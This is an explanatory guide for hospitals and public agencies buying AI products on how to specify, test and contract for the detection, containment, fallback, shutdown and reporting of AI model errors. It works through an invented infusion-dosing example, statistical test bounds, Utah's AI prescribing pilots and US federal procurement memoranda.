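# What buyers should demand from AI vendors about failure handling in safety-critical procurement

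## What failure handling means for a buyer who depends on a vendor's model

Failure handling covers the arrangements for noticing an AI model's errors, stopping them from doing harm, keeping the work going, recording and reporting what happened, correcting the cause and paying for any damage. It matters most to hospitals, public agencies and operators of critical systems, because mistakes by the AI products they buy can injure people. The buyer's contract is with the vendor, the company that sells the product. But the vendor often builds on a model from another company, the model supplier, which has usually promised the buyer nothing. The buyer can't inspect or repair the model, so it has to arrange most of its protection before it signs the contract.

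*Safety Critical Systems* (Knight, 2002) defines a system as safety-critical if its failure could kill people or seriously damage property or the environment. This definition depends on the consequences of failure rather than the technology, so the same language model is safety-critical when it recommends a drug dose but not when it drafts a press release.

The example from here on is an invented hospital that buys a tool built on another company's language model. The tool reads a patient's record and recommends an infusion rate, the speed at which a pump delivers a drug into the body. A nurse confirms the rate and the pump runs it. The figures are also invented, to keep the arithmetic easy. The tool makes 50,000 recommendations a year, of which 1%, or 500, are wrong. One in ten of those, or about one a week, is a dangerous error, meaning that it could injure someone if a nurse acts on it.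 Even so, a nurse who confirms five recommendations a shift would see a dangerous error only about once in 200 shifts.

### Fault, error, failure, hazard and harm

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines the standard terms. A failure occurs when a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of an error, and it can lie dormant for years until an input activates it.

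A failure in one system can become a fault in the next. Suppose the model has a fault: it handles patients with failing kidneys badly. When it computes a wrong rate for such a patient, that is an error, and when the tool displays the rate, the tool has failed. For the hospital, the tool's failure is an external fault that introduces an error into the dosing process. That process fails only when the pump runs at the wrong rate, so someone can still prevent the injury before then.

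Medical device rules define harm as injury or damage to health, property or the environment, and a hazard as a potential source of harm, such as too much of a drug flowing into a vein. The Johner Institute's *Hazard and hazardous situation* treats a wrong number on a screen as a link in a chain that can end in a hazard, since a display injures nobody directly. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum's *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025) takes a broader view and counts delayed, inappropriate or erroneous information as a hazard. A buyer should prefer the broader definition in its contract, because under the narrower one a vendor could argue that the hazard began at the drug pump rather than with the wrong number.

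The contract also needs its own definitions, because standards define the same terms differently. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) follows an international standard in which a fault is a manifestation of an error, the reverse of the order above. A vendor's promise to "report all faults" could therefore cover different events depending on which definition applies.

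### Why AI differs from ordinary software

A conventional dose calculator with a bug tends to give the same wrong answer to the same input, so its vendor can reproduce the bug and fix it. A language model errs at some rate across many inputs, and it may answer the same question differently the second time. The contrast is not absolute, since Avižienis and colleagues observe that most faults left in large software are elusive and surface only under rare combinations of conditions.

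*User Beware* (Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots on three antibiotic-dosing cases, all involving patients with kidney injury. When one investigator gave the same product the same prompt three times, the recommended daily dose varied by 50% on average for the most consistent product and by 469% for the least consistent. These were mostly free products from mid-2025, and experts also differ on these cases, so the variation may not be as large in a current commercial tool. But current tools may well still vary because their text generation also involves chance, and a buyer should ask what the vendor has done about it.

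Wrong answers also tend to look like right ones. In one response that Hambrick and colleagues describe, the chatbot correctly calculated how fast a dialysis machine would clear a drug from a 10 kg child, then recommended at most half the dose that the literature supports. An error like this, which gives no sign that anything is wrong, is a silent failure. Avižienis and colleagues instead call it an "unsignaled failure" and use "silent failure" for a system that delivers no output at all, so the contract needs to define this term too.

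Fact-checking would not catch most such errors either. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) sorted 178 failures of a language model that reviewed patients' medicines. Only 25 were factual, such as invented information or a misapplied guideline. The other 153 were failures to reason about the patient or the setting, most often overconfidence that led to premature action. *RxEval* (2026) reports similar patterns in newer models, such as overlooking a documented allergy or failing to infer kidney impairment from laboratory values.

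An obvious error in an infusion rate is far less likely to reach the patient than a silent error of the same size. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a classification of breakdowns in the infrastructure that serves language models, goes further and claims that detectability almost entirely determines severity. That goes too far for a hospital, where severity also depends on the drug.

If an outside supplier's model fails, the failure is an external fault for the vendor's tool, and the tool's failure is in turn an external fault for the hospital. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI agents that call outside services, and separates timing failures (the answer comes late or never) from content failures (the answer comes and is wrong or unusable). Hospital staff will notice a late answer, but a wrong answer can arrive on time, with no delay to alert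 them. Staff also may not know which model produced it. Two of the six products that Hambrick and colleagues tested did not disclose their model version.

Nobody can put a firm probability on a model's failure in advance. IMDRF finds no broad consensus on how to estimate the chance that software fails, and suggests setting that chance to 1 and estimating the risk from the other factors. A buyer can likewise assume that a dangerous error will occur and ask what happens next.

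### Why an accuracy figure does not answer the question

Suppose two products each give the right rate in 49,500 of 50,000 cases, so both vendors can truthfully advertise 99% accuracy. The first is the hospital's tool, which shows a wrong rate without warning in the other 500 cases, 50 of which are dangerous. The second withholds its answer and alerts a pharmacist in 400 of those 500 cases, which leaves 100 wrong rates on the screen. If it withholds the same share of dangerous errors as of other errors, 10 of those 100 are dangerous.

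But if the second product abstains only on harmless mistakes, all 50 dangerous ones remain. So the buyer needs to know how many of the dangerous errors the product withholds, which can't be worked out from an overall abstention rate.

Real models differ in just this way. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of its 2025 models on a test of factual questions:

| Model | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
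|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 52% | 26% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 1% | 75% |

A buyer choosing by accuracy would pick o4-mini and get almost three times as many wrong answers. Among current models on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test of factual recall, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%, but Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. The hallucination rate is the share of a model's non-correct responses in which it gave a wrong answer instead of a partial one or none. These tests cover facts, not doses, so they show only that a buyer has to ask for both numbers.

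### One dangerous error in seven steps

A patient is receiving morphine at 2 millilitres an hour. Overnight the patient's kidneys begin to fail, so the body clears the drug more slowly and the right rate drops to 1 millilitre an hour. The tool doesn't account for the new blood result and recommends 4.

*Detection* comes first, and only someone at the hospital, or a check inside the product, can do it in time. The nurse, a pharmacist or a verification layer might catch the mistake. A verification layer is a separate component or person that can block an output before it takes effect, and the simplest kind is a fixed dose limit. The hospital must have arranged for the screen to show the latest blood results and the current rate beside the recommendation, and for someone to have time to read them. Human review alone is a weak plan. *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments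 medication safety* (2025) tested pharmacists on 91 prescribing-error scenarios, and even the best arrangement, a pharmacist working with a language model, reached 61% accuracy. If the hospital's staff caught 61% of dangerous errors, about 20 of the 50 would get through each year, though catching errors in written scenarios is different from catching them at a bedside.

*Containment* means keeping the wrong rate from reaching this patient and the same mistake from reaching others. The nurse can refuse the rate. The hospital must then be able to turn the tool off for morphine, or for the whole ward, at any hour and without asking the vendor, so it needs a switch it controls and a named person with authority to use it. The vendor can warn or disconnect its other customers, but only if it learns of the problem.

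When the tool is off, the ward needs a *fallback*, a way to do the work while the AI is unavailable or not trusted. Here a pharmacist calculates the rate from a written protocol, so the hospital must keep the protocol current and a pharmacist on call. A fallback lowers the risk but doesn't remove it, because people also make errors. *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* (2026), a study of ward-round records for poisoned patients, found potentially high-harm errors in 0.8% of the physicians' records, compared with 2% and 3.1% for two language models.

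*Recording* is easy to skip, because a nurse who rejects a bad rate and moves on leaves no trace of the near miss. The model may not give the same answer again, so nobody can count on recreating the event later. The log must hold the inputs, the exact output, the model version, the time and what the nurse did. The vendor has most of this data, so the contract must give the hospital access to it.

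*Reporting* then means sending the record to people who can use it. The hospital tells the vendor and, where the law requires, the regulator. Only the vendor is in a position to tell the model supplier. The vendor should also report failures to the hospital, because a mistake with a rare drug that one hospital might see once in several years could appear every month across all the vendor's customers. The hospital and vendor need to agree on contacts, deadlines and what counts as reportable before they sign.

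The hospital can contribute to *correction* only by restricting how it uses the tool. The vendor can change its instructions to the model, add checks or return to an earlier version. Only the model supplier can change the model itself, and the hospital has no contract that lets it compel the supplier to do so. But the hospital can get the vendor to promise to make the tool safe by some means within a set time, retest it before it returns to the ward, and search the logs for other patients for whom it made the same mistake.

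The last stage is *compensation*. An injured patient will often claim against the hospital first, and what the hospital recovers from the vendor depends largely on the contract, including any liability cap (the most that one party can be made to pay). The hospital needs insurance and a right to the tool's logs before a claim arises. Without a record of what the tool recommended, it will struggle to show that the tool was wrong.

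### Safe states, and work that cannot stop

A safe state is a condition the system can enter in which the hazard is under control. For many machines, that means being switched off. Avižienis and colleagues call a system fail-halt if it fails only by stopping and fail-safe if it fails only in ways that do minor harm, so a fail-halt system is fail-safe only where stopping does little harm.

During an infusion, the recommendation tool can halt at any moment, but the pump often cannot stop safely, least of all when its drug is holding up a patient's blood pressure. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA)'s 2014 guidance on infusion pumps counts under-delivery and delay as delivery errors alongside over-delivery, and lists an infusion that stops prematurely among its example hazards. The safe state therefore has to describe the patient's treatment as well as the software, which here means holding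 the last approved rate and calling a pharmacist.

Even that state is acceptable only for a limited time. The morphine patient's last approved rate was 2, already twice what failing kidneys allow, so holding it may be tolerable for a short while and dangerous by evening. For each drug, the hospital should write down which state counts as safe, for how long, and who has to act before the time runs out. Some work, such as ambulance dispatch, can't be safely paused at all, so the fallback has to be staffed and ready before anything fails.

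### Two hard cases

If the tool abstains 10,000 times a year, about 27 times a day, and these abstentions cover all 50 dangerous errors, still only one abstention in 200 prevents a dangerous error. Staff will learn that from experience. Hospitals have seen this pattern with medication alerts. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) cites override rates above 90% and describes overriding as a habit that leads clinicians to miss true warnings. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (2022) counted about 4.4 million alerts at two Saudi hospitals, of which staff overrode 95%, without documenting a reason for 37.7%. Many overrides are correct, so the rate alone does not prove harm, but in the sample reviewers examined, drug allergy alerts were among those staff most often overrode inappropriately.

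Staff also ignore an abstention differently from a warning, because an abstention gives them no number to accept. A busy nurse may ask again, and a model whose answers vary may produce a rate the second time. Constant hedging is a weak safeguard too. Claude acknowledged uncertainty in all 18 of its answers to Hambrick and colleagues and ChatGPT did so in none, so neither pattern helps a reader tell the good answers from the bad. An alert should count as detection only if somebody acts on it. The buyer should therefore ask what share of abstentions were warranted, measure how staff respond, and have the tool send repeat requests to a pharmacist.

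The other case is a fallback to staff who have lost the skill to work without the model. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) found one study with direct evidence of lost skill, by Budzyń and colleagues in Poland. The study covered colonoscopy, where AI helps doctors spot growths in the bowel. Nineteen experienced doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of unassisted procedures before AI was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two three-month periods without randomization, so a change in patients or season could explain some of the drop.

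*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after AI use, and found no significant loss of skill. Experienced doctors found larger polyps in 28.3% of procedures before AI use and 27.2% after. This weakens the case for rapid deskilling, but a moderate decline is still within the margin of error, and most of the doctors had done only 100 to 300 procedures with the AI.

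Neither study covered dose calculation, nurses who have relied on a tool for years, or new staff who never learned to work without one. The hospital won't know whether its fallback works until it switches the tool off on a planned day, has staff set rates by the written protocol while a pharmacist checks each one, and records the mistakes and the time taken.

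## Due diligence: evidence about failures before signing

A hospital can rehearse switching a tool off before buying it as well as afterwards, and it has more leverage beforehand because the vendor still wants the sale. Many buyers spend that time on a questionnaire, often with questions taken from a published framework. For a tool that can injure someone, the most important questions are how anyone will detect an error, what the fallback is, who can switch the system off, and what happens when the model supplier's model fails.

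### What the frameworks cover

The *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), a voluntary, general framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists outcomes relevant to all four questions. These include monitoring a system in production, demonstrating that it can fail safely, making someone responsible for deactivating it, and having contingency processes for failures in high-risk third-party systems. NIST is now revising the framework. The White House told it to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. None of these topics concerns failure handling, but a contract that cites the framework should still name the version.

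NIST's *Generative AI Profile*, a 2024 companion to its AI Risk Management Framework, is more specific than the framework and applies to models like the one behind the hospital's tool. Its suggested actions include testing the fallback (which may be manual), writing down the criteria for deactivation, and regularly rehearsing how to respond to incidents involving another company's technology.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023, sets requirements for a management system, meaning the policies, roles, records and reviews an organization uses to run its AI work. Auditors can certify that a company meets it. Its annex lists 38 controls, which cover monitoring, event logs, communication about incidents and the division of responsibilities with suppliers and customers. None deals specifically with fallback or with switching a system off.

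IEEE 3119-2025, which the engineering association IEEE released in May 2025, is the only one of the main frameworks specifically about buying AI (IEEE, 2025). According to its abstract, the process runs from defining the problem through evaluating vendors and negotiating the contract to monitoring it. The named steps do not include fallback or shutdown, so a buyer who follows them should add both to the negotiation.

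American hospitals also have guidance from the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group. The Coalition for Health AI (2025) called it the first installment of its work with the Joint Commission, and 24x7, a trade magazine, reported plans for playbooks and a voluntary certification program. The guidance's seven elements include ongoing quality monitoring and voluntary safety reporting (Becker's Hospital Review, *Joint Commission issues AI guidance for healthcare organizations*), but none is about fallback or shutdown. The guidance is non-binding, as the lawyers Yoo, Ratican and colleagues point out in *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*.

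Banks have checked other companies' models for longer than hospitals have, but current US banking guidance would not cover a tool like the hospital's. In April 2026 US regulators replaced guidance that dated from 2011. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, announces the new guidance on validation, monitoring and vendor products. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as novel and rapidly evolving, so it would not cover the tool's model. It also excludes simple rule-based software, so it would not cover the fixed limit on the model's output.

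The new text sets no enforceable standards either. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell says generative tools remain subject to the general risk management expectations for banks, and KPMG reports that regulators may still act on unsafe or unsound practices. The regulators also intend to request information about generative AI, which CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described as planned in July.

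The regulators' 2023 guidance on third-party relationships is more useful to a hospital. It applies to vendors of any kind and covers continuity plans, subcontractors and the right to terminate. The OCC bulletin does not rescind it.

In the table, "no separate item" means that a framework has no control, element or named step for the subject, although its general language may still apply to it.

| Framework | Detecting errors | Fallback | Switching off | Third-party model failure |
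|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework 1.0 (2023, under revision) | Monitoring in production | System can fail safely | Someone has responsibility to deactivate | Contingency processes |
| NIST *Generative AI Profile* (2024) | Monitoring and incident tracking | Tested, may be manual | Written criteria | Rehearsed response plans |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | Monitoring and event logs | No separate item | No separate item | Division of responsibilities |
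| IEEE 3119 (2025) | Contract monitoring | No separate item | No separate item | No separate item |
| Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI (2025) | Quality monitoring, voluntary reporting | No separate item | No separate item | No separate item |
| Bank guidance on models (2026) | Validation and monitoring, but not of generative AI | No separate item | No separate item | Validation of vendor products, but not of generative AI |
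| Bank guidance on third parties (2023) | Monitoring of the vendor | Continuity plans | Termination rights only | Covers subcontractors |

Only NIST's two documents cover all four subjects, and nobody certifies compliance with them, so a buyer learns very little from a vendor's claim to be "aligned with NIST". The buyer should instead ask to see the written criteria for deactivation, the name of the person who applies them and the record of the last rehearsal.

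Most of these frameworks are written for the organization that runs the AI, which in this case is partly the hospital. A vendor cannot know, for example, who on the ward will calculate a morphine rate by hand at three in the morning.

### Certificates, test results and safety cases

Vendors can offer three kinds of evidence. Buyers can judge the value of each more easily if they consider a specific error, such as the recommendation of 4 millilitres of morphine an hour for a patient who needed only 1 because their kidneys were failing.

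An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that an outside auditor examined how the vendor manages its AI work and found that it met the standard. If the hospital reports the morphine error, a certified vendor should have a process for logging it and dealing with the cause. That is useful, but the auditor did not test whether the tool takes new blood results into account, and two certified vendors can have very different error rates. The certificate may not cover the product, so the hospital should ask for the certificate's scope and for the "statement of applicability", in which the vendor lists the controls it adopted and justifies the ones it left out. A certificate held by the model supplier does not cover what the vendor built on top of the model.

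Test results can provide direct evidence about the error. If the tool gave an acceptable rate in 300 cases of patients with failing kidneys, the hospital has some evidence of how the tool might handle the morphine patient. But the results apply only to the version the vendor tested and to similar cases, and an average over all patients can hide poor results in one group. A test of the tool alone also can't show what a nurse will do when the screen recommends 4.

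A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil installations after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people in 1988. In England, NHS standards require them from both the manufacturers of health software (DCB0129) and the organizations that deploy it (DCB0160).

For the hospital's tool, one claim in the safety case might be that a patient with failing kidneys will not receive a dangerous dose of morphine on the tool's recommendation. That claim could rest on four others:

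- New blood results reach the tool within ten minutes.
- The tool withholds its answer if the latest result is more than 12 hours old.
- A fixed limit blocks any increase of more than half the current rate until a pharmacist approves it.
- A pharmacist responds to the alert within 15 minutes.

Each claim needs its own evidence, such as a test of the laboratory connection or the times from a night-shift drill. The buyer can then look for the weakest safeguard. If the laboratory connection goes down for six hours, for example, the newest result in the record may be only eight hours old but already wrong, and the tool would still answer. The morphine patient's rate was 2, so the limit would have blocked a jump to 4 even if every earlier safeguard had failed.

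A safety case can also omit a hazard or become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft with a recent safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's report on the official inquiry he led, found that the safety case had missed the key dangers. The people who prepared the safety case had assumed that an aircraft with a long flying record was safe anyway, and had treated the work as paperwork. A buyer of AI could easily make the same assumption about a product that hundreds of hospitals already use.

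The hospital should therefore ask for a short safety case and use it to decide what to test. A certificate gives the hospital little reason to expect more than decent records.

### Four tests to run before signing

The hospital tests the tool on several hundred of its own past infusions, which it keeps from the vendor so that the vendor can't adjust the product to pass. The hospital removes the patients' names, and two pharmacists independently agree on an acceptable range for each case before anyone sees the tool's answer. If the tool runs on the vendor's servers, using the cases reveals them to the vendor, so the hospital should keep a second set for retesting after any correction.

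The test set should contain a larger share of difficult patients than the ward normally sees, and the hospital should report the tool's results for those patients separately. It should also keep separate counts of right answers, withheld answers, harmless errors and dangerous errors. Because the tool's answers may vary between runs, the hospital should run some cases several times and fail any case that produces even one dangerous answer.

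To test how the tool handles missing or corrupted inputs, the testers take cases it got right and change the data. They delete the kidney result, or replace today's with last month's. They enter a weight in pounds where the tool expects kilograms, so a 70 kg patient is recorded as 154 kg. In most of these cases the tool should withhold its answer and show which input is the problem.

Comparing the output with that for the undamaged case is also informative. If the tool recommends the same morphine rate with and without the kidney result, either it filled in the missing value or it never used the result, and both are reasons to investigate.

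To test an outage at the model supplier, the vendor blocks the connection to the supplier in a test copy of the product while hospital staff work through invented patient cases. The testers should try a complete loss of service, then a two-minute delay, then an answer that breaks off halfway. The worst outcome is a screen that keeps showing an earlier rate as if it were new.

Some products switch to a backup model instead. That keeps the service running, but the backup has its own error rate, so the hospital needs to run the hidden cases on it too.

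The hospital rehearses shutdown and fallback on a night shift, using invented patients. Someone reports a dangerous recommendation, and the hospital times the response, including how long it takes to reach the person with authority to switch the tool off. It also checks whether recommendations already on the screen disappear or a nurse can still confirm them. Pharmacists then set the rates from the written protocol.

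The rehearsal also shows whether the hospital has enough staff. The tool makes almost six recommendations an hour. If a pharmacist needs 12 minutes for each one, the fallback takes about 68 minutes of pharmacist time every hour, so one on-call pharmacist can't keep up even on an average night.

### How many clean cases are enough

Even if the tool makes no dangerous errors in a test, the hospital still has to work out how high the true rate could be. If the tool makes dangerous errors at rate *p*, and the cases are independent, the chance of *n* cases in a row without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound on this error rate, which is roughly 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

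| Clean cases | Upper bound on dangerous errors | At 50,000 recommendations a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 1,500 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 300 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 150 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 50 |

A hypothetical tool whose true rate of dangerous errors is 0.1% would get through a 300-case test without a dangerous error about 74% of the time, so a hospital could conclude very little from a clean result. It would get through a 3,000-case test without one only about 5% of the time.

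A buyer that rejects every product with a single failure will reject many that meet its target. A tool with an error rate of 0.05%, half the target, would have only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 cases without a failure. The buyer can instead allow one failure in about 4,750 cases, or two in about 6,300, and support the same claim of 0.1%. But it has to choose the rule before the test starts. If the vendor can keep adding cases until the figures look good, the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

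The bound also applies only to the mix of patients in the test. Suppose patients with failing kidneys account for 2% of recommendations, or 1,000 a year. A test of 3,000 typical cases would include about 60 of them. If none of those 60 had a dangerous error, the bound for that group would be 5%, or up to 50 dangerous errors a year. Testing another 240 kidney cases without finding an error would lower the bound to 1%, or up to 10 a year. Reviewing those cases would be a much better use of the pharmacists' time than reviewing 240 more ordinary patients.

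The assumption most likely to fail is that the test cases are independent. Ten recommendations for one patient over two days are closer to one independent case than to ten, and running the same case ten times adds no new cases.

Checking 3,000 cases at five minutes each would take 250 hours of pharmacist time. A silent trial can reduce that. The tool runs on current patients, but nobody on the ward sees its output, and staff set the rates as usual. The tool would produce 3,000 recommendations in about 22 days, though collecting 3,000 from different patients would take longer. Pharmacists then review every case where the tool and the staff disagreed, plus a sample where they agreed, since they can both be wrong.

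Even a tool that passes the test could make almost one dangerous error a week. To show that the rate is below 0.01%, or five a year, the hospital would need 30,000 cases without a dangerous error, which few buyers could collect before signing. The rest of the protection has to come from checks that stop errors before they reach the patient and from monitoring after the tool goes live.

### Utah's pilot of AI acne prescriptions

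In October 2026 Utah began a one-year pilot in which an AI from the start-up Nolla Health prescribes topical acne treatments to adults. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. The AI then prescribes directly, and a physician reviews each decision afterwards, until the 500th patient. After that, physicians check a weekly sample.

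Accounts of the details differ. According to the company's post, quoted in ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), two physicians approve each prescription in the first stage and a 10% sample each month in the last. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* describes the second stage as roughly the next 500 patients, which would make about 600 in all.

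If the first 100 prescriptions contain no dangerous error, the 95% upper bound on the dangerous error rate is 3%. If there are still none when full review ends, the bound is 0.6% for a total of 500 prescriptions, or 0.5% for 600. For the hospital's tool, a bound of 0.6% would mean up to 300 dangerous errors a year.

However, the AI can meet the conditions for moving between stages without having a clean record. ABC News reports that the company must reach 95% agreement with physicians, have no serious adverse events and obtain written approval from the state. Agreement of 95% allows five disagreements in the first 100 cases, and the figure doesn't show whether they concerned the strength of a cream or a treatment that the patient should never have had. In the first stage, physicians can also stop a bad prescription before it reaches the patient, so an absence of adverse events reflects the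 physicians' work as well as the AI's. The AI first acts alone with patient 101, so 400 patients will have used it that way by the 500th. Even if none of them has a serious adverse event, the upper bound on the rate of such events will be 0.75%.

Nolla also has evidence from before the launch. The company told ASCO AI in Oncology that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in real cases, and its chief medical advisor, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that it had tested over 10,000 cases. Ten thousand independent cases without a dangerous error would support an upper bound of 0.03% on the dangerous error rate, a much stronger bound than the pilot's first two stages can provide. But Fadul did not tell KSL how many dangerous errors there were in those cases, which a buyer would need to know.

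The last stage is weak against silent failures. Suppose the AI writes 1,000 prescriptions a month, and each month one is dangerous without anyone noticing. A 10% sample has a one in ten chance of including it. After ten months, there is still about a one in three chance that reviewers have never seen such an error. Physicians also review every case with a side effect or an escalation, which should catch many of the errors that patients notice.

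None of this makes the pilot reckless, because the AI can only choose from preapproved treatments, it doesn't handle severe acne, and the wrong acne cream will usually do far less harm than too much morphine. A bound of 0.6% may well be good enough for acne treatment, but the schedule would be a poor model for a product that sets infusion rates.

Utah's earlier pilot with Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions for 192 drugs, has more review but also higher stakes. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports a plan to review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. If reviewers found no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 1.2% after the first 250 patients and 0.24% after all 1,250. Those bounds would cover all the drugs together, so they would be weak evidence about any one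 drug.

The state's medical board worried that this AI would authorize refills without the necessary clinical oversight. The Utah Department of Commerce stressed in *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) that a physician was still approving every renewal in the first phase. According to the State of Utah's slides on the early data, reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. This comparison is useful to buyers because a disagreement with one pharmacist doesn't prove that the tool was wrong. The slides also list changes to the pilot, including the removal of one drug and outside validation of the reported data. Close review at the start can therefore improve a product even when it covers too few cases to establish a low error rate.

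A hospital shouldn't treat Nolla's state authorization as evidence of safety. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) grants relief from certain state rules and expressly does not endorse the product. But the form of the agreement is worth copying. It obliges Nolla to follow its safety protocol, and all the parties must approve any change to the protocol in writing. The hospital could write its own stages into the contract, with larger numbers: a silent trial of 3,000 cases, then a period in which a pharmacist approves every rate, then ordinary use. The contract should also specify what would return the tool to the previous stage, such as one dangerous error or an unannounced change of model.

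### The objection that questionnaires reward paperwork

Small vendors have good reason to dislike this process. NIST's framework has 72 outcomes, its *Generative AI Profile* adds more than 200 suggested actions, and IEEE 3119 is 177 pages long. A buyer who turns all of that into questions will get the best answers from the company with the largest compliance department, and a firm of five people with a safer product may not bid at all. It is also easy to write "yes, we have a process for that". The bank regulators' OCC bulletin gives a related warning that practices that work for one bank may be ineffective for another with different risks.

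A buyer who runs tests can skip much of the questionnaire. An afternoon of testing the product on damaged inputs can replace a long list of questions about data quality. A simulated outage shows how the product behaves without its supplier, while a written continuity plan only describes how it should behave. A small vendor with a good product can pass these tests.

Testing shifts much of the burden to the hospital. A large hospital can probably find 250 hours of pharmacist time, but a small one often can't. Several hospitals could share the main test and each add a hundred or so local cases, as long as they keep replacing the shared cases so that vendors can't learn them. Vendors would also benefit, since they could go through one serious test instead of twenty questionnaires.

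Some questions have to stay in the questionnaire because the hospital can't answer them by testing the tool before signing. It needs to know which model and version the tool uses, how much notice the model's supplier must give before withdrawing it, how long the vendor keeps its logs, and how soon the vendor will tell customers about a dangerous error elsewhere. The answers are promises about the vendor's future conduct, so they belong in the contract too.

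## What public procurement rules require when a model errs

Governments have turned some of these promises into purchasing rules and standard contract terms. In the United States, two memoranda from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) bind federal agencies, and the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates many federal purchases, has its own AI contract clause. The European Commission has published voluntary model clauses for public bodies. A private hospital doesn't have to follow these texts, but it can copy their wording.

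A buyer who copies public procurement rules should check whether each rule requires a term or only encourages it. If a rule says that an agency "must" include a term, the vendor has to accept it or lose the sale, but if the rule only "encourages" the term, the agency may give it up for a lower price.

To illustrate the American rules, suppose the hospital with the infusion tool belongs to the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), a federal agency.

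### High-impact AI and the fail-safe

OMB's memorandum M-25-21, from April 2025, governs how agencies use AI. Its strictest part covers "high-impact" AI, whose output serves as a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The memorandum presumes that AI for treating patients is high-impact. AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight, so the hospital can't avoid the rules just by pointing to the nurse who confirms each rate.

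An official can rebut the presumption by explaining in writing why the output is not a principal basis for the decision. That would be hard to show for the infusion tool, because a nurse who encounters a dangerous error about once in 200 shifts will probably come to rely on the number on the screen.

For high-impact AI, the agency must:

- test the AI before using it, in a way that reflects real conditions
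- complete an impact assessment, which an independent reviewer inside the agency checks and a named person signs to accept the risk
- monitor the AI for unforeseen problems, including those that follow a change to the system, its data or its setting
- train the staff who operate it
- ensure suitable human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable
- offer people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate
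- let users and the public give feedback.

The fail-safe is the only item on the list that deals directly with containing an error. It has to minimize "the risk of significant harm", but the agency needs one only "when practicable and consistent with existing agency practices". The memorandum doesn't define a fail-safe. For the infusion tool, it could be a fixed dose limit that blocks the recommendation, holds the last approved rate and calls a pharmacist, but a vendor could also claim that an on-screen warning qualifies. The hospital should therefore describe in the contract the fail-safe it wants.

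A right of appeal works better for AI used in benefits decisions than for AI used to give drugs. Someone who loses a benefit because of a wrong output can ask a person to reconsider, but an appeal comes too late once morphine is in a patient's bloodstream.

An agency must safely discontinue a high-impact use that doesn't meet the minimum practices, with two main exceptions. Its chief AI officer can waive a practice that would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations, but the waiver must be recertified every year. Small, time-limited pilots are also exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them, though they must still follow the practices where practicable. The pilot exemption is more worrying for a hospital because staff know least about the tool's mistakes during a pilot, so the VA hospital should have the fail-safe working before it uses the tool with its first patient.

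Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to adopt the practices or stop using the AI. The news site FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. Some had met the requirements, others had reclassified uses or still had work to finish, and a few appeared to have missed the deadline entirely. FedScoop named six agencies that met the deadline, including the VA, NASA and the Labor Department. The agencies reported on themselves, so their answers are weak evidence that their fail-safes work in practice. Some of the reclassified uses may never have been high-impact, but reclassifying a use removes the duty to have a fail-safe without making the AI any safer.

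All of these duties fall on the agency. If the tool recommends 4 millilitres of morphine an hour for the patient with failing kidneys, M-25-21 doesn't require the vendor to do anything, so the agency needs a contract that sets out the vendor's duties.

### The right to test, and the option to demand repairs

The Office of Management and Budget's companion memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), covers AI contracts. It applies to contracts from solicitations issued since the end of September 2025 and to later renewals of older contracts. It doesn't apply to national security systems or to common commercial products that contain AI, such as a word processor that corrects spelling.

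The strongest terms concern testing. Contracts must let the agency regularly monitor and evaluate the AI's performance and risks, such as every quarter or twice a year. The agency must define the data for its independent evaluations, and the vendor must give it the access and time to complete them. The agency can let the vendor run the tests, but it must oversee them closely and require results detailed enough for someone else to verify or reproduce, if practicable. The contract must also describe the vendor's testing procedures, and it can't prevent the agency from sharing the results internally.

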